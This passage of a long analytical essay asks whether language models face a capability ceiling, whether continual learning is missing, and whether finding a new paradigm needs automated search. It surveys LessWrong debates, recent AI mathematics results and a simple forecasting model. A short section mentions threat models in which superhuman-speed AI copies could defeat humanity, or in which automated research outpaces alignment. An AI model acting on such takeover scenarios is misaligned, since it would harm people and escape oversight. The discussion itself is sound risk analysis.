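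The second premise needs more than fast agents. Training runs take computing power no matter how quickly an agent thinks, and later improvements may need more runs than earlier ones. The limit may also be hard to recognise. Steven Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau, but in an interview in early 2026 he dropped the word, because chess engines keep getting better at chess and so have not plateaued either. He now expects language models to keep improving while certain abilities stay out of reach. This claim is more careful but harder to test, because rising benchmark scores don't count against it.

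### Odd failures and missing ideas

Ruthenis bases the case for a ceiling on simple mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" or giving the stock answer to a riddle whose wording has changed. Any particular mistake may disappear in the next model, but new ones of the same kind kept appearing. Progress is usually measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Yet models that could do much longer tasks still got some trick riddles wrong, though these take a person only a minute or two, and often repeated the mistake when asked to reconsider. Ruthenis infers that a model responds to a blend of similar problems from its training instead of the problem it has been given.

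A LessWrong commenter who shares this view compares language models to a Taylor polynomial, which approximates a function closely near one point but can be badly wrong elsewhere. The polynomial x − x³/6, which approximates sin x, matches it to three decimal places at x = 0.5, but at x = 4 it gives −6.67 when the true value is −0.76. In this analogy, more training widens the region where the approximation is good but doesn't turn it into the real function.

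The analogy describes what a ceiling would look like but doesn't show that one exists. People also make systematic errors, and the region might grow until it covers everything that matters. Ruthenis's own scenarios allow for this, since models with the same odd failures could be heading for an "impending awakening", in which a later model abruptly stops failing in those ways.

The more important charge is that language models have no new ideas. *A Bear Case*, an essay by Ruthenis from earlier in 2025, predicted continued progress but held that no known way of improving the models would be enough for AGI. By October, Ruthenis thought that language models had not shown any ability to innovate, and that apparent examples turned out not to be innovation when examined. Ruthenis admitted having no precise definition of innovation.

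Byrnes offered a possible mechanism in his interview. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, and that later training with rewards adds little. He mentioned a study in which a reward-trained model's first answer was usually one that the original model would have given within a thousand tries. If reward training mostly selects among things the model could already produce, truly original ideas should remain very rare. Byrnes added that he doesn't work at a laboratory, and that outside researchers may not know the laboratories' best methods.

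### Learning that accumulates

Byrnes expects a ceiling mainly for a different reason, which is that language models lack continual learning. A person who works on a subject for a year comes to see it differently and uses that new understanding to learn the next thing. A language model's parameters, however, are normally fixed once training ends. What it works out later goes into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, or into notes that it can reread.

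Byrnes illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Between 30,000 BC and today, people invented language, science and technology with no outside source of training data. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed in a data centre with a virtual world to explore, would do anything similar in thousands of years. He allows that a model might invent a single deep concept, such as schemes, which transformed algebraic geometry in the twentieth century. But he doesn't think the model could then spend months working with that concept and building others on it while holding all the new knowledge in its context window.

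His interviewer suggested a simple remedy, in which another process takes notes on the model's work and starts a new training run every few days. A LessWrong commenter had proposed a similar but larger scheme, in which a million copies of one model each gather a week of experience. The next model then trains on what they learned, much as people pass knowledge from one generation to the next.

Byrnes replied that everything depends on which experience goes into the training data. A model can't become smarter just by training on whatever it writes. In an exchange with other commenters, he worked out the simplest case. If the model samples text at its natural frequencies and trains on a very large amount of it, nothing changes, because the model already gives each continuation the probability with which it appears in that text. If it samples at a lower "temperature", which favours the likelier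 options, each round of training makes those options likelier still. At a temperature of 0.5, each round squares the odds between two options, so a 60% probability becomes 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

The obvious improvement is to let the model think for a long time and train only on its finished conclusions. Byrnes thinks this might work for a while, but he expects the model to get worse over the long run. It would eventually make mistakes, training would lock them in, and the false beliefs would lead to further mistakes.

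Another commenter answered that this problem comes from training on unchecked output. Agents that run experiments and have people review their work add information the model didn't have. The commenter compared the raw output to the laboratory notebooks of a million graduate students. Reading the notebooks wouldn't turn a schoolchild into a scientist, but reading the papers, reviews and textbooks based on them might.

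Checking matters a lot when each of a model's conclusions builds on the one before. If 90% of the conclusions are right, only about 35% of chains of ten will contain no errors. With a check that passes every correct conclusion and removes nine in ten of the wrong ones, the figure rises to about 90%.

Where reliable checks exist, models already learn from their own output. GRPO does this whenever it rewards a correct answer, and in one stage of Athanor's recipe the model trained on its own shortest correct solutions. So the lock-in argument applies only where nobody can easily tell a good conclusion from a bad one, for example when judging whether a new concept is worth developing. Byrnes would point out that mathematicians built up their subject for centuries without proof-checking software, relying on their sense of what was right. It is not yet known whether a language model's judgement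 can become good enough to do the same. His argument doesn't rule that out, though he is right that notes and retraining alone don't guarantee it.

Some of Byrnes's predictions are practical to test. He guesses that if he spent a year developing an unusual programming language in private, a coding agent would be worse at using it than he would be. He also expects that a fast language model with no reinforcement learning would do badly at controlling an oddly shaped robot after a month of practice.

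### Researchers who are building something else

Several prominent researchers have acted on the belief that language models are not enough. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a feature from the AI news site Transformer, describes what they are building.

Before leaving Meta in 2025, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that scaling language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. While a language model predicts the next token, JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes predictions about that summary, so it can ignore details that don't matter. LeCun wants to pair this with a system that acts, observes the results and plans by simulating its options. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.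 LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, has also raised more than $1 billion. He wants systems to learn from their own experience rather than by imitating human data, just as AlphaZero learned chess without studying any human games. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, wants to combine language models with explicit symbolic reasoning. He compares a language model to a net that always has some holes, however tight the weave.

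These bets show that well-informed people take the third premise seriously, but they are weak evidence that it is true. The researchers disagree about what is missing, so most of their diagnoses could be wrong. Early results are also inconclusive. When Cao's company presented a butterfly-wing lattice as an inventive answer to a design problem, the journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and thought its answer looked similar. The head of another start-up said today's general world models, which predict how a scene will change, are roughly at the stage of GPT-2.

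The evidence is mixed on whether language models already learn how the world works. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. In a later study, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city contained impossible routes. A model can therefore predict well even when its internal picture of the world is badly flawed.

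Present neural networks in general, not just language models, may need far more experience than people do to learn the same skill. According to Transformer, Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours. Waymo's system isn't a language model, so if it does need far more experience than a person, moving away from language models wouldn't necessarily fix the inefficiency.

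Leaders of the large laboratories are also unsure whether improving the present recipe will be enough. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the Transformer architecture, to study new architectures.

### New ideas in mathematics

A 2026 result challenges the claim that language models don't have new ideas. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. Erdős expected the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane to grow barely faster than n. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, although human mathematicians substantially improved on it within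 weeks.

Using a distant field's ideas could still count as recombination, but the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe that way. OpenAI released the proof, among other results, on October 6 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The conjecture, due to Subhash Khot, implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method provides.

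Proofs in this area often encode each possible answer as a long string and then test a few positions for consistency. A common encoding, the long code, uses 2ᵏ bits to encode one of k answers. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" using a strange recursive construction, and that this code was neither the long code nor the short code, a known alternative.

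Moshkovitz also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and thought many of its citations were irrelevant. She suspects a more natural proof may exist. When Aaronson wrote, the day after the release, people understood almost none of the new proofs. But the one in this paper came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Ten days after that release, an internal Claude model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the logic problem Zhang and colleagues' search also tackled. Trying every setting of n true-or-false variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods were known, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, their exponents always had to grow in proportion to n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions,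 which is a harder problem.

The model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of a hundred long books. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result also has a formal version in Lean. An internal OpenAI model independently reached a similar result at about the same time.

These discoveries show that language models can innovate, at least in mathematics, so the 2025 claim no longer holds as Ruthenis stated it. The discoveries also count against the view that such models only retrieve and rearrange what they have read, because an expert who knew the literature on unique games didn't recognise the proof's central construction.

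They don't refute everything Ruthenis said about mathematics. In the same October 2025 essay, Ruthenis predicted that language models might automate formal mathematics without being generally intelligent. The models could recall far more theorems than any person and consider more of them at once, so they could solve problems that would force a human mathematician to invent something. Success at proving theorems was therefore compatible with even the most pessimistic scenario. But Ruthenis didn't foresee that the models would do some of the inventing.

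### Given goals and checkable proofs

The remaining defence is that people chose the goals and computers could check the answers. The first part is well supported. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results it published into 372 groups. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so the agents needed little guidance once they had a problem, but someone had already decided that the problem was worth solving.

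With unique games, that decision was a large part of the achievement. Khot's conjecture gave researchers a single statement that, if true, would explain why many different problems are hard to approximate. It also attracted people who were making progress at about the same time as the AI, though by different methods. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

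According to *The Month AI Conquered Math*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged this gap in August 2026, when he said that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Some sceptics had made the same distinction earlier, so the defence is more than an excuse they made up after losing the argument. One LessWrong commenter had said that solving open problems was weak evidence of general intelligence, while originating mathematical concepts would be fairly strong evidence.

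By that commenter's standard, though, the results count somewhat against the argument. The new code is a mathematical concept that nobody asked for. The prompt gave only the final goal, so the model had to come up with the intermediate ones. A model that can do this has some ability to decide what is worth trying, even if it has not shown that it can choose the problem.

Checkable problems may well have been essential for training the model, and they let OpenAI find the successes among thousands of attempts. Being able to check a proof doesn't make discovering it routine, though. A proof checker can reject a false step, but it can't propose a recursive code. A search also can't simply work towards such a proof by raising a score, because a half-finished proof doesn't have one.

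Checkability matters more to whether the same ability would carry over to AI research. A computer can confirm a proof from its text alone, but testing a new learning system takes training runs and a fair measure. A laboratory that can try 4,000 mathematical problems and keep the successes can't do the same with 4,000 paradigms at full size. This may be partly why neither the models nor the human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study invented anything.

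Another objection comes from *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026), which argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems and proofs, which machines now produce, are a residue. This may be right about mathematics, but it has less force for machine learning, where a better learning rule trains better models whether or not anyone understands it, as DiscoRL's did. Understanding would matter if the next discovery depended on it, and that version of the objection overlaps with Byrnes's. Byrnes allowed that a language model might come up with a deep concept, so the new code doesn't contradict him. A better test of his view would be whether later models can use that code to develop a body of theory over several months.

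Only a narrower version of the third premise survives. Language models can have new ideas in pursuit of a goal, but they have not shown that they can choose important goals or build up a new field over a long period. This fits Kirgis and colleagues' study, in which agents kept going with a failing approach instead of rethinking it. The narrower premise is weaker support for a permanent ceiling, because later models may gain abilities that the models of 2026 lack, just as models apparently gained the ability to make original constructions. If models lack only the ability to choose goals, people can choose the goals for them. For example, anyone could ask an agent today to find a system that keeps learning from experience.

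### Short of general intelligence, but strong enough

The commenter who called the paradigm AGI-incomplete allowed that it might still end with a tool so powerful that laboratories could easily use it to develop real AGI or to take over the world. Another participant replied that this would be much the same in practice as automated research leading directly to superintelligence.

With this exception, a search outside the paradigm would still be needed, but improving the present recipe would be a way to build the system that does the searching. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, applied the idea to continual learning, Byrnes's main example. He told Transformer that scaling doesn't have to solve it automatically, because a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning". He doesn't expect this soon, since he thinks leaving the current paradigm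 will be too hard for language models.

There is a tension here for anyone who accepts the original third premise. If a model can't have new ideas, it is hard to see how it could find a new paradigm. Ruthenis suggests a way round this that needs little creativity from the model:

1. Someone proposes a way to formalise a poorly understood subject, together with some theorems that ought to follow.
2. A language model quickly proves or refutes them.
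3. If they fail, the person proposes a different formalisation.
4. Eventually one may lead to a rich set of connected results, which suggests that it is the right theory.

This is a nearly blind search over paradigms, which automatic proof makes practical. It would work best for subjects whose central questions are mathematical. Ruthenis also thinks that automated mathematics might let theory guide AI research with fewer resources than experiments require. A search would then need fewer training runs, but only if the theory predicted how large systems behave, which present theory mostly doesn't. The results of October 2026 make step 2 much more realistic than it was a year earlier, and suggest that a model could also help with step 1.

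A tool of this kind could be dangerous before it found anything. Ruthenis thinks familiar kinds of planning, carried out at superhuman speed by billions of copies, might be enough to defeat humanity without innovation, but would bet against it. Byrnes also leans towards thinking that language models couldn't do it, but says he doesn't know.

Ruthenis adds that safety research would fare badly in the "sleepwalking singularity". Agents can check whether a model's loss has fallen or its benchmark score has risen, but they have no comparable check for whether it shares human values. Automated research could therefore make models steadily more capable while their alignment fell behind.

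## The argument that no separate search over paradigms is needed

People who doubt that a search outside the present recipe is needed have four different reasons. These don't all contradict the same claim, because "needed" can mean that the present recipe can't reach transformative capability, that it could do so only at an impractical cost, or that machines rather than people must find its replacement.

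| Reason for doubt | What it contradicts, if it is right |
|---|---|
| Improving the present recipe is enough | All three claims |
| New ways of learning appear during ordinary training | The ceiling, where the case for it rests on a missing way of learning |
| Paradigms differ only by degree | The ceiling, as a sharp boundary |
| People or a general-purpose model will find the next paradigm | Only the claim that a purpose-built search must find it |

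### Scaling, fixing and scaling again

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to. Every so often someone has an idea that makes AI far more efficient, such as the Transformer or mixture of experts, in which each token uses only part of a large network. Mostly, though, researchers take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Clark considers this mainly engineering, and AI is already very good at engineering.

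His evidence is a long list of benchmarks. In one, a model has to speed up the training code of a small language model. Claude's average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Agents did less well at post-training small open models, where the best scored 25% to 28% and the developers' own versions scored 51%. Those scores may already be out of date, since Athanor's agents later matched Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of one such model.

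Clark accepts that progress would be slower without new insights. How much slower depends on what those insights would have done. If routine work doubles training efficiency every year, missing an idea that makes training ten times as efficient delays progress by about 3.3 years. But extra efficiency can't make up for missing an idea that gives models an ability they would otherwise never have. Clark's two examples are both about efficiency. His argument is much weaker if the missing idea is something like continual learning.

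His forecast is also narrower than the claim that the present recipe suffices, because an AI system could build slightly better versions of itself for years without becoming expert at most intellectual work. Lambert (2026) makes roughly this objection in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He agrees that models will be superhuman engineers of large GPU systems within a few years, and that this will make experiments far easier. But he doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature", and he expects good ideas to become more valuable as execution gets easier.

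Measurement is another problem. In early 2025, a LessWrong commenter who used language models for programming argued that laboratories improve what they can score, so progress on benchmarks overstates progress on everything else. One of the commenter's examples was judging what matters in a messy situation, which research also requires. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, says each environment takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one observed failure in a frontier model. If models now gain abilities one repair at a time, automating the repairs helps only with failures that somebody has noticed and can test for.

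Similar objections have a poor record, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, pointed out in early 2025 that experts kept naming things language models could never do without a new paradigm, and that the models then did them within a year or two. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are further examples. This is decent evidence against confident claims that the current paradigm has a ceiling, but it mostly concerns tasks that someone could score.

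Another LessWrong commenter estimated that growth in computing power will have to slow around 2030 to 2032, and that easily available training text will run short at about the same time. If language models haven't fully automated AI research by then, the commenter would take that as strong evidence that the sufficiency view is wrong and a new paradigm is necessary.

Someone could also expect a new paradigm to dominate progress from AGI to superintelligence and still think that today's recipe will reach AGI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists paradigm shifts as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, better coordination between agents and recursive self-improvement.

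### A way of learning that nobody designed

Even if today's models lack some way of learning, researchers may not need to search for a learning rule that provides it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had written an algorithm for this in-context learning. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", for instance, a model of this kind can continue with "maison" without any change to its parameters.

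In-context learning comes from next-token prediction because text repeats itself. Suppose that in a passage of random digits, 7 3 9 1 is followed by 7 3 9. A model that doesn't use the repetition gives every digit a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30 on the next one, whereas a model that uses it might give the digit 1 a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Training on a lot of text in which names, arguments and formats recur therefore trains the model to learn from earlier text in its context.

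Gradient descent is the outer loop here, and in-context learning is the inner loop. The outer loop gets plenty of information because each token tests how well the model has learned from the tokens before it. Because each trial of the inner learner is so short, the shortage of information that Byrnes describes doesn't arise.

The comments under *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* contain an argument about how much this proves. Byrnes had written that people directly invented every known learning algorithm and would probably invent AGI's too. One commenter applied his own definition, on which a learning algorithm can read a book and then understand its subject better. GPT-3 could read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it, so it seemed to qualify. Byrnes added a note to his post accepting that an automated search had produced a learning algorithm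 in that sense, but said it would not be enough for AGI by itself.

Byrnes had said that when people work on a hard question, what they learn in the first half of the work is essential to their thinking in the second half, and that GPT-3 didn't work this way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that GPT-3 does exactly this when it learns from examples in a prompt.

Byrnes answered by distinguishing between combining existing ideas and building lasting new knowledge. A person who has never seen a banana hat understands one at once by combining ideas about bananas and hats. That needs no lasting change in the brain, and Byrnes thought GPT-3's in-context learning was similar. Learning linear algebra is different, because each concept builds on earlier ones and the connections between them have to last. He thought a model would need to store this kind of knowledge in its parameters,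 because its temporary activity holds much less and it was hard to see how that activity could overwrite a false belief already stored in the parameters.

Shah replied that an AI system could learn linear algebra by writing to an external memory, without changing its parameters. Byrnes thought retrieval was a bigger problem than capacity. Someone who takes a job repairing bicycles builds up thousands of small pieces of knowledge, such as how a loose chain feels, and each comes to mind when it is relevant. Notes don't come to mind this way, so the more someone writes down, the harder it is to find the right note when it's needed.

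Another commenter partly agreed with Byrnes, and found it odd that a model that learned English in training and French afterwards would store the two languages in completely different ways. Shah found this plausible anyway, and expected some outer algorithm to move the new knowledge into the parameters later. The commenter expected something similar, with developers alternating between training the model and using it for days or more at a time.

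By the end they had narrowed the disagreement to whether a system could be AGI without editing its own parameters after training. Shah thought it could, with some caveats. Byrnes thought that a system unable to add to its own structured knowledge would be limited however much computing power it had. For example, he said that a system useful for AI alignment research would have to absorb lessons such as "We already tried that idea and it doesn't work".

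Agents in 2026 learn that lesson from notes. Ning and colleagues' specialists, for example, made far more progress with their shared record of failed trials than without it. So Shah's external memory is very useful over a few days of research. Nobody has shown that it works for building up a new subject over months, where Byrnes's worry about notes growing too long to use applies most strongly.

In-context learning may also be limited to the timescale on which it was trained. Next-token training rewards a model for learning across one stretch of text, so the ability develops over that length. Developers can train on longer tasks, but each trial of the inner learner then takes longer, and when tasks last months there are again too few trials.

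In-context learning therefore shows that a recipe's lack of a learning rule doesn't mean someone must search for one, though people often infer this. The recipe could still have a ceiling if the missing ability is learning that lasts. The commenter who raised the example of French also bet that AGI would update its parameters during use by a learned rule, not by ordinary gradient descent. If that's right, developers may need a level 3 search, or they may get the rule as a by-product of training, as they did with in-context learning.

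### Whether insight speeds up separately from engineering

Another reply is that "paradigm" is too vague to support a claim about what is needed. Byrnes and Kokotajlo argued about this on LessWrong in early 2025, after Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland made a case for fast progress. Lifland started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, and asked what else AI would need to make algorithmic progress five times faster.

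Byrnes objected that RE-Bench doesn't involve developing new paradigms or concepts. He suggested that near-future AI might automate performance tuning and similar work but be little help with new concepts. If automating conceptual work requires new concepts, there is a chicken-and-egg problem.

Kokotajlo doubted that the distinction would hold up under philosophical scrutiny or further progress, and compared it to old debates about whether language models "truly understand". He was willing to add it to Lifland's list of gaps, but asked why crossing it would take years if research was already moving five times faster.

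Byrnes answered with the example of belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities in which connected variables pass messages to each other. Judea Pearl published it in 1982. It can run on a 1960s mainframe or even an abacus, so a lack of computing power hadn't delayed its discovery, and Byrnes doubted that many automated engineers would have produced it sooner.

The example turned out not to support his argument. Radford Neal, who works on machine learning and statistics, replied that Robert Gallager had invented the method around 1960 to decode error-correcting codes. Neal had recognised in 1996 that Gallager's method and Pearl's were the same. Another commenter explained that Gallager hadn't noticed how general his method was, while Pearl wanted exact answers and so considered only tree-structured problems. The breakthrough was to use the method as an approximation on many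 kinds of problems. An AI system that had read every paper could have suggested the connection decades earlier.

The same commenter made a similar argument about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The commenter said that game-playing programs had already used self-play, tree search and image-style networks, and that combining them was clever engineering that looked like a breakthrough only in hindsight.

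Byrnes agreed in reply that he had described a spectrum as a binary, and that he couldn't say how science differs from engineering in AI. He still thought that research runs from grunt work to insight, and that AI might become less useful towards the insight end. A further comment compared this to manufacturing, which has automated clocks far more thoroughly than haircuts. Kokotajlo agreed that a single speed for all research is a simplification. But he disputed both that AI needs a new paradigm before it can generate paradigms, and that fast coding would do little to help people find them. Byrnes said he was raising a possibility, not arguing that it was true.

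A spectrum doesn't remove Byrnes's problem, because different parts of the spectrum can still speed up at different rates. Suppose a new paradigm takes ten years, half of it engineering and half waiting for the right idea. Making the engineering ten times faster cuts the total to 5.5 years. Lifland thought very cheap experiments would also help researchers find ideas sooner, which is plausible, since people get many of their ideas from experiments. The two sides mainly disagree about how much sooner.

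Kokotajlo also asked how anyone would measure progress along such a spectrum. There was no good answer at the time, but Jaffe and Sherburn's scale from tuned to invented submissions now provides a rough measure, and recent models have moved slightly along it. Work in the composed class, which joins two existing ideas, can still be a major advance, as belief propagation was.

### Two changes of objective in language models

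The history of language models best supports the spectrum view, because people changed the training objective twice but kept most of the recipe.

Early GPT models learned only to predict the next token. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT added human feedback. People ranked the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r that predicted the rankings. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer w to answer l is

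P(w preferred to l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(w) − r(l))))

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The language model then trained to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its starting point. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The other change was using rewards to train models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way, in September 2024. DeepSeek published a similar recipe in January 2025, using GRPO and rewards that a program could compute.

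In their simplest forms, all three objectives change the parameters θ in the same way:

change in θ ∝ weight × ∇ log p(text)

Each step makes a piece of text more probable, or less probable if the weight is negative. The objectives differ in where the text comes from and how the weight is set.

| Objective | Who writes the text | Weight | How people judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Mostly people | 1 for all of it | Loss on fresh text |
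| Human feedback | The model | The reward model's score, with a penalty for drifting | Which answers people prefer |
| Rewarded reasoning | The model | Whether the answer is right, compared with the rest of its group | Share of hard problems solved |

Each stage kept the Transformer, the tokens and the gradient-based optimiser, and started from the parameters that the previous stage had produced. The field arguably stayed within one paradigm through both changes. Someone who predicted in 2021 that next-token prediction would hit a ceiling might have been right, but researchers could still build on the existing models.

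But the last column of the table changed too, which is the main difficulty with concluding that auto-research would have made the same steps. A loop that kept only changes that lowered the loss on fresh text would probably have rejected both, while a loop designed to make answers more useful to people might have accepted both, because that purpose never changed. So the history suggests that small steps can add up to a large change if the search has a broad enough measure of success, but most auto-research loops have a narrow one.

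Both steps are also at the near end of the spectrum. People added stages after next-token prediction, but the leading language models still begin with it. This record provides little evidence about replacing that foundation with, for example, a system that learns continually from its own experience.

The spectrum view therefore makes the ceiling less definite, but it has no bearing on whether there would be enough resources to make the required changes, or on who would find them.

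### Leaving the next paradigm to people

In his 2021 post, Byrnes expected people to invent learning algorithms that improve on the Transformer, as the Transformer had improved on earlier ones. He saw GPT-3 as support for this view, because a simple algorithm that people understood had learned a great deal about the world.

Byrnes also appealed to the history of engineering. People who built flying machines with flapping wings studied how animals fly and tested their ideas, rather than running generations of automated search over body plans. A commenter answered that machine learning is unlike those fields because it already relies on massive automated search, in the form of training. Byrnes partly accepted this, but added that people had kept improving the outer algorithms too.

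Byrnes also listed several possible sources for the layout of a brain-like system, including automated architecture search. People could copy ideas from neuroanatomy, or guess a sensible design and adjust it by trial and error, as he presumed the inventors of U-Net had done with their network for dividing images into regions. The system could also find useful connections while it ran. People can therefore do without an automated search over designs if the other methods work.

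Laboratories seem willing to change course. One speaker in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue, took o1's release as evidence that the leading laboratories aren't too locked into one paradigm to innovate when returns diminish. That inference is reasonable, but o1 was an easy case because it built on the models the laboratories already had and soon produced better scores. A new paradigm that needed years of investment before it beat the old one would be a harder test.

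The more serious doubt is how quickly people will find the next paradigm, since nobody can schedule its discovery. That is a reason to want automated search, as Clune does, but it isn't evidence that people will fail to find one without it.

AI agents can help people search for new paradigms even if the agents have no radical ideas. According to one LessWrong commenter, testing many unfamiliar ideas on small models takes mostly researchers' time, while testing a small adjustment on a full-sized model takes mostly computing power. Automated engineers save researchers' time, so they should help most with testing unfamiliar ideas.

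The commenter also guessed that laboratories used about 63% of their computing power for training, 33% for serving users and 4% for experiments. On those figures, a laboratory that paused large training runs could have about sixteen times as much for experiments. If the guess is even roughly right, the amount of exploration depends heavily on how laboratories choose to use their computing power, though small experiments can be misleading about radical designs.

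### A general-purpose model as the researcher

A model that works as an ordinary researcher might also find a new paradigm. It would read papers, form hypotheses and run experiments, with no special machinery for searching over paradigms. Marblestone, for example, suggests that a scaled-up model might invent continual learning.

The same commenter who discussed experiments thought such a model would have plenty to work with, because published computer science and neuroscience contain many ideas that were never fully explored. Combining old ideas or trying them on modern hardware should produce some successes, even if most attempts fail. Belief propagation supports this, since it was known in one field for decades while researchers in another needed it.

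However, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents have so far been poor at starting afresh when an idea fails. A further objection comes from *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, which includes the view that the ability to originate ideas is what people mean when they ask about AGI. On that view, a model that could find the next paradigm would already be AGI, so it couldn't be how anyone first gets there.

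This objection is weaker against transformative capability as defined here. Most expert researchers never originate a paradigm, so a model could do expert-level work in most fields without being able to originate one. A model could also be unusually good at inventing learning algorithms while remaining bad at much else, just as the models of 2026 are unusually good at mathematics.

If a general-purpose model replaced next-token prediction with something better, it would have done auto-meta-research even if no one had built it for that purpose, because the term describes what a search revises.

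| Who proposes the new paradigm | Who decides whether it is better | Is this auto-meta-research? |
|---|---|---|
| People, with agents running the experiments | People | No |
| A general-purpose model that people have asked for ideas | People | In part |
| A general-purpose model running its own research programme | The model, within a broad purpose that people set | Yes |
| A program built to search over paradigms | The program, within a broad purpose that people set | Yes |

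Part of the dispute is therefore about wording, since two people could predict the same events and still disagree about whether auto-meta-research is needed. One might say it is needed because the present recipe has a limit and machines will have to find the way past it, while the other might say it isn't because a sufficiently capable model will do the research itself.

Human research could count as an outer loop. A commenter on Byrnes's 2021 post suggested that AI has its own version of evolution, in which programs compete for money, academic prestige and researchers' attention, and the better code spreads. In that sense, people have been searching over paradigms for decades, and the dispute is over how much of that search machines will take over.

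Once the wording is settled, two disagreements remain. The first is whether people have to find a new paradigm before models can. They do if only a transformative model could find one and the present recipe can't produce such a model, but not if a weaker model could find one. The second is what developers should build. Someone who trusts general-purpose models to find new paradigms would spend money on making them more capable, while someone who doesn't would build archives of varied candidates, early tests that need little compute, and rules for keeping ideas that look weak.

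A general-purpose model would probably need some of that machinery anyway. It would have to decide how long to keep working on a design that still scores worse than the current recipe, and general research skill doesn't provide a standard for deciding that. Human researchers don't have a reliable standard either. They manage partly because they disagree, so some group keeps working on an idea after everyone else has dropped it. Copies of one model might lack that disagreement and all drop the idea at about the same time.

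## What the distinction does to forecasts

Whoever finds the next paradigm, the search would take time, and a forecast that only extends the progress of today's models leaves that time out. A simple two-stage model shows how much this can matter:

time = A/s + P/r

At today's pace, it would take A years to bring the present paradigm to its limit and P more years to find and develop a new one. Automation makes the first kind of work s times as fast and the second r times as fast.

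If A = 4, P = 6, s = 10 and r = 1.5, the first stage takes 0.4 years and the second takes 4, for a total of 4.4 years instead of 10. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured P or r. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 years |
| The first stage takes no time at all | 4.0 years |
| Both stages start now and run side by side | 4.0 years |
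| The search for a paradigm goes three times as fast as today (r = 3) | 2.4 years |
| No new paradigm is necessary (P = 0) | 0.4 years |

Once s is large, making it larger barely helps. Overlapping the two stages doesn't help much either, because the second is so much longer than the first. But overlap is more realistic than running one stage after the other, since LeCun, Silver and others are already looking for alternatives.

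Two forecasters could therefore agree about everything current models can do and still give forecasts that differ elevenfold, because one thinks P is zero. Someone who gives each view a 50% chance gets an average of 2.4 years, but shouldn't expect that outcome, since the time is 0.4 years under one view and 4.4 years under the other.

The model's weakest assumption is that r stays fixed. If the first stage ended with models that could search for paradigms ten times as fast as people do today, the second stage would take 0.6 years and the total would be one year.

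### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander offered a way to estimate P in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who think that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. He argues that even if AGI does need one, it doesn't follow that AGI is far off.

His argument uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. Suppose that a years have passed since the last big advance, and that the present is equally likely to fall at any point between that advance and the next. The wait will exceed t more years only if less than a/(a + t) of the whole interval has passed, so

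chance of waiting more than t years = a / (a + t)

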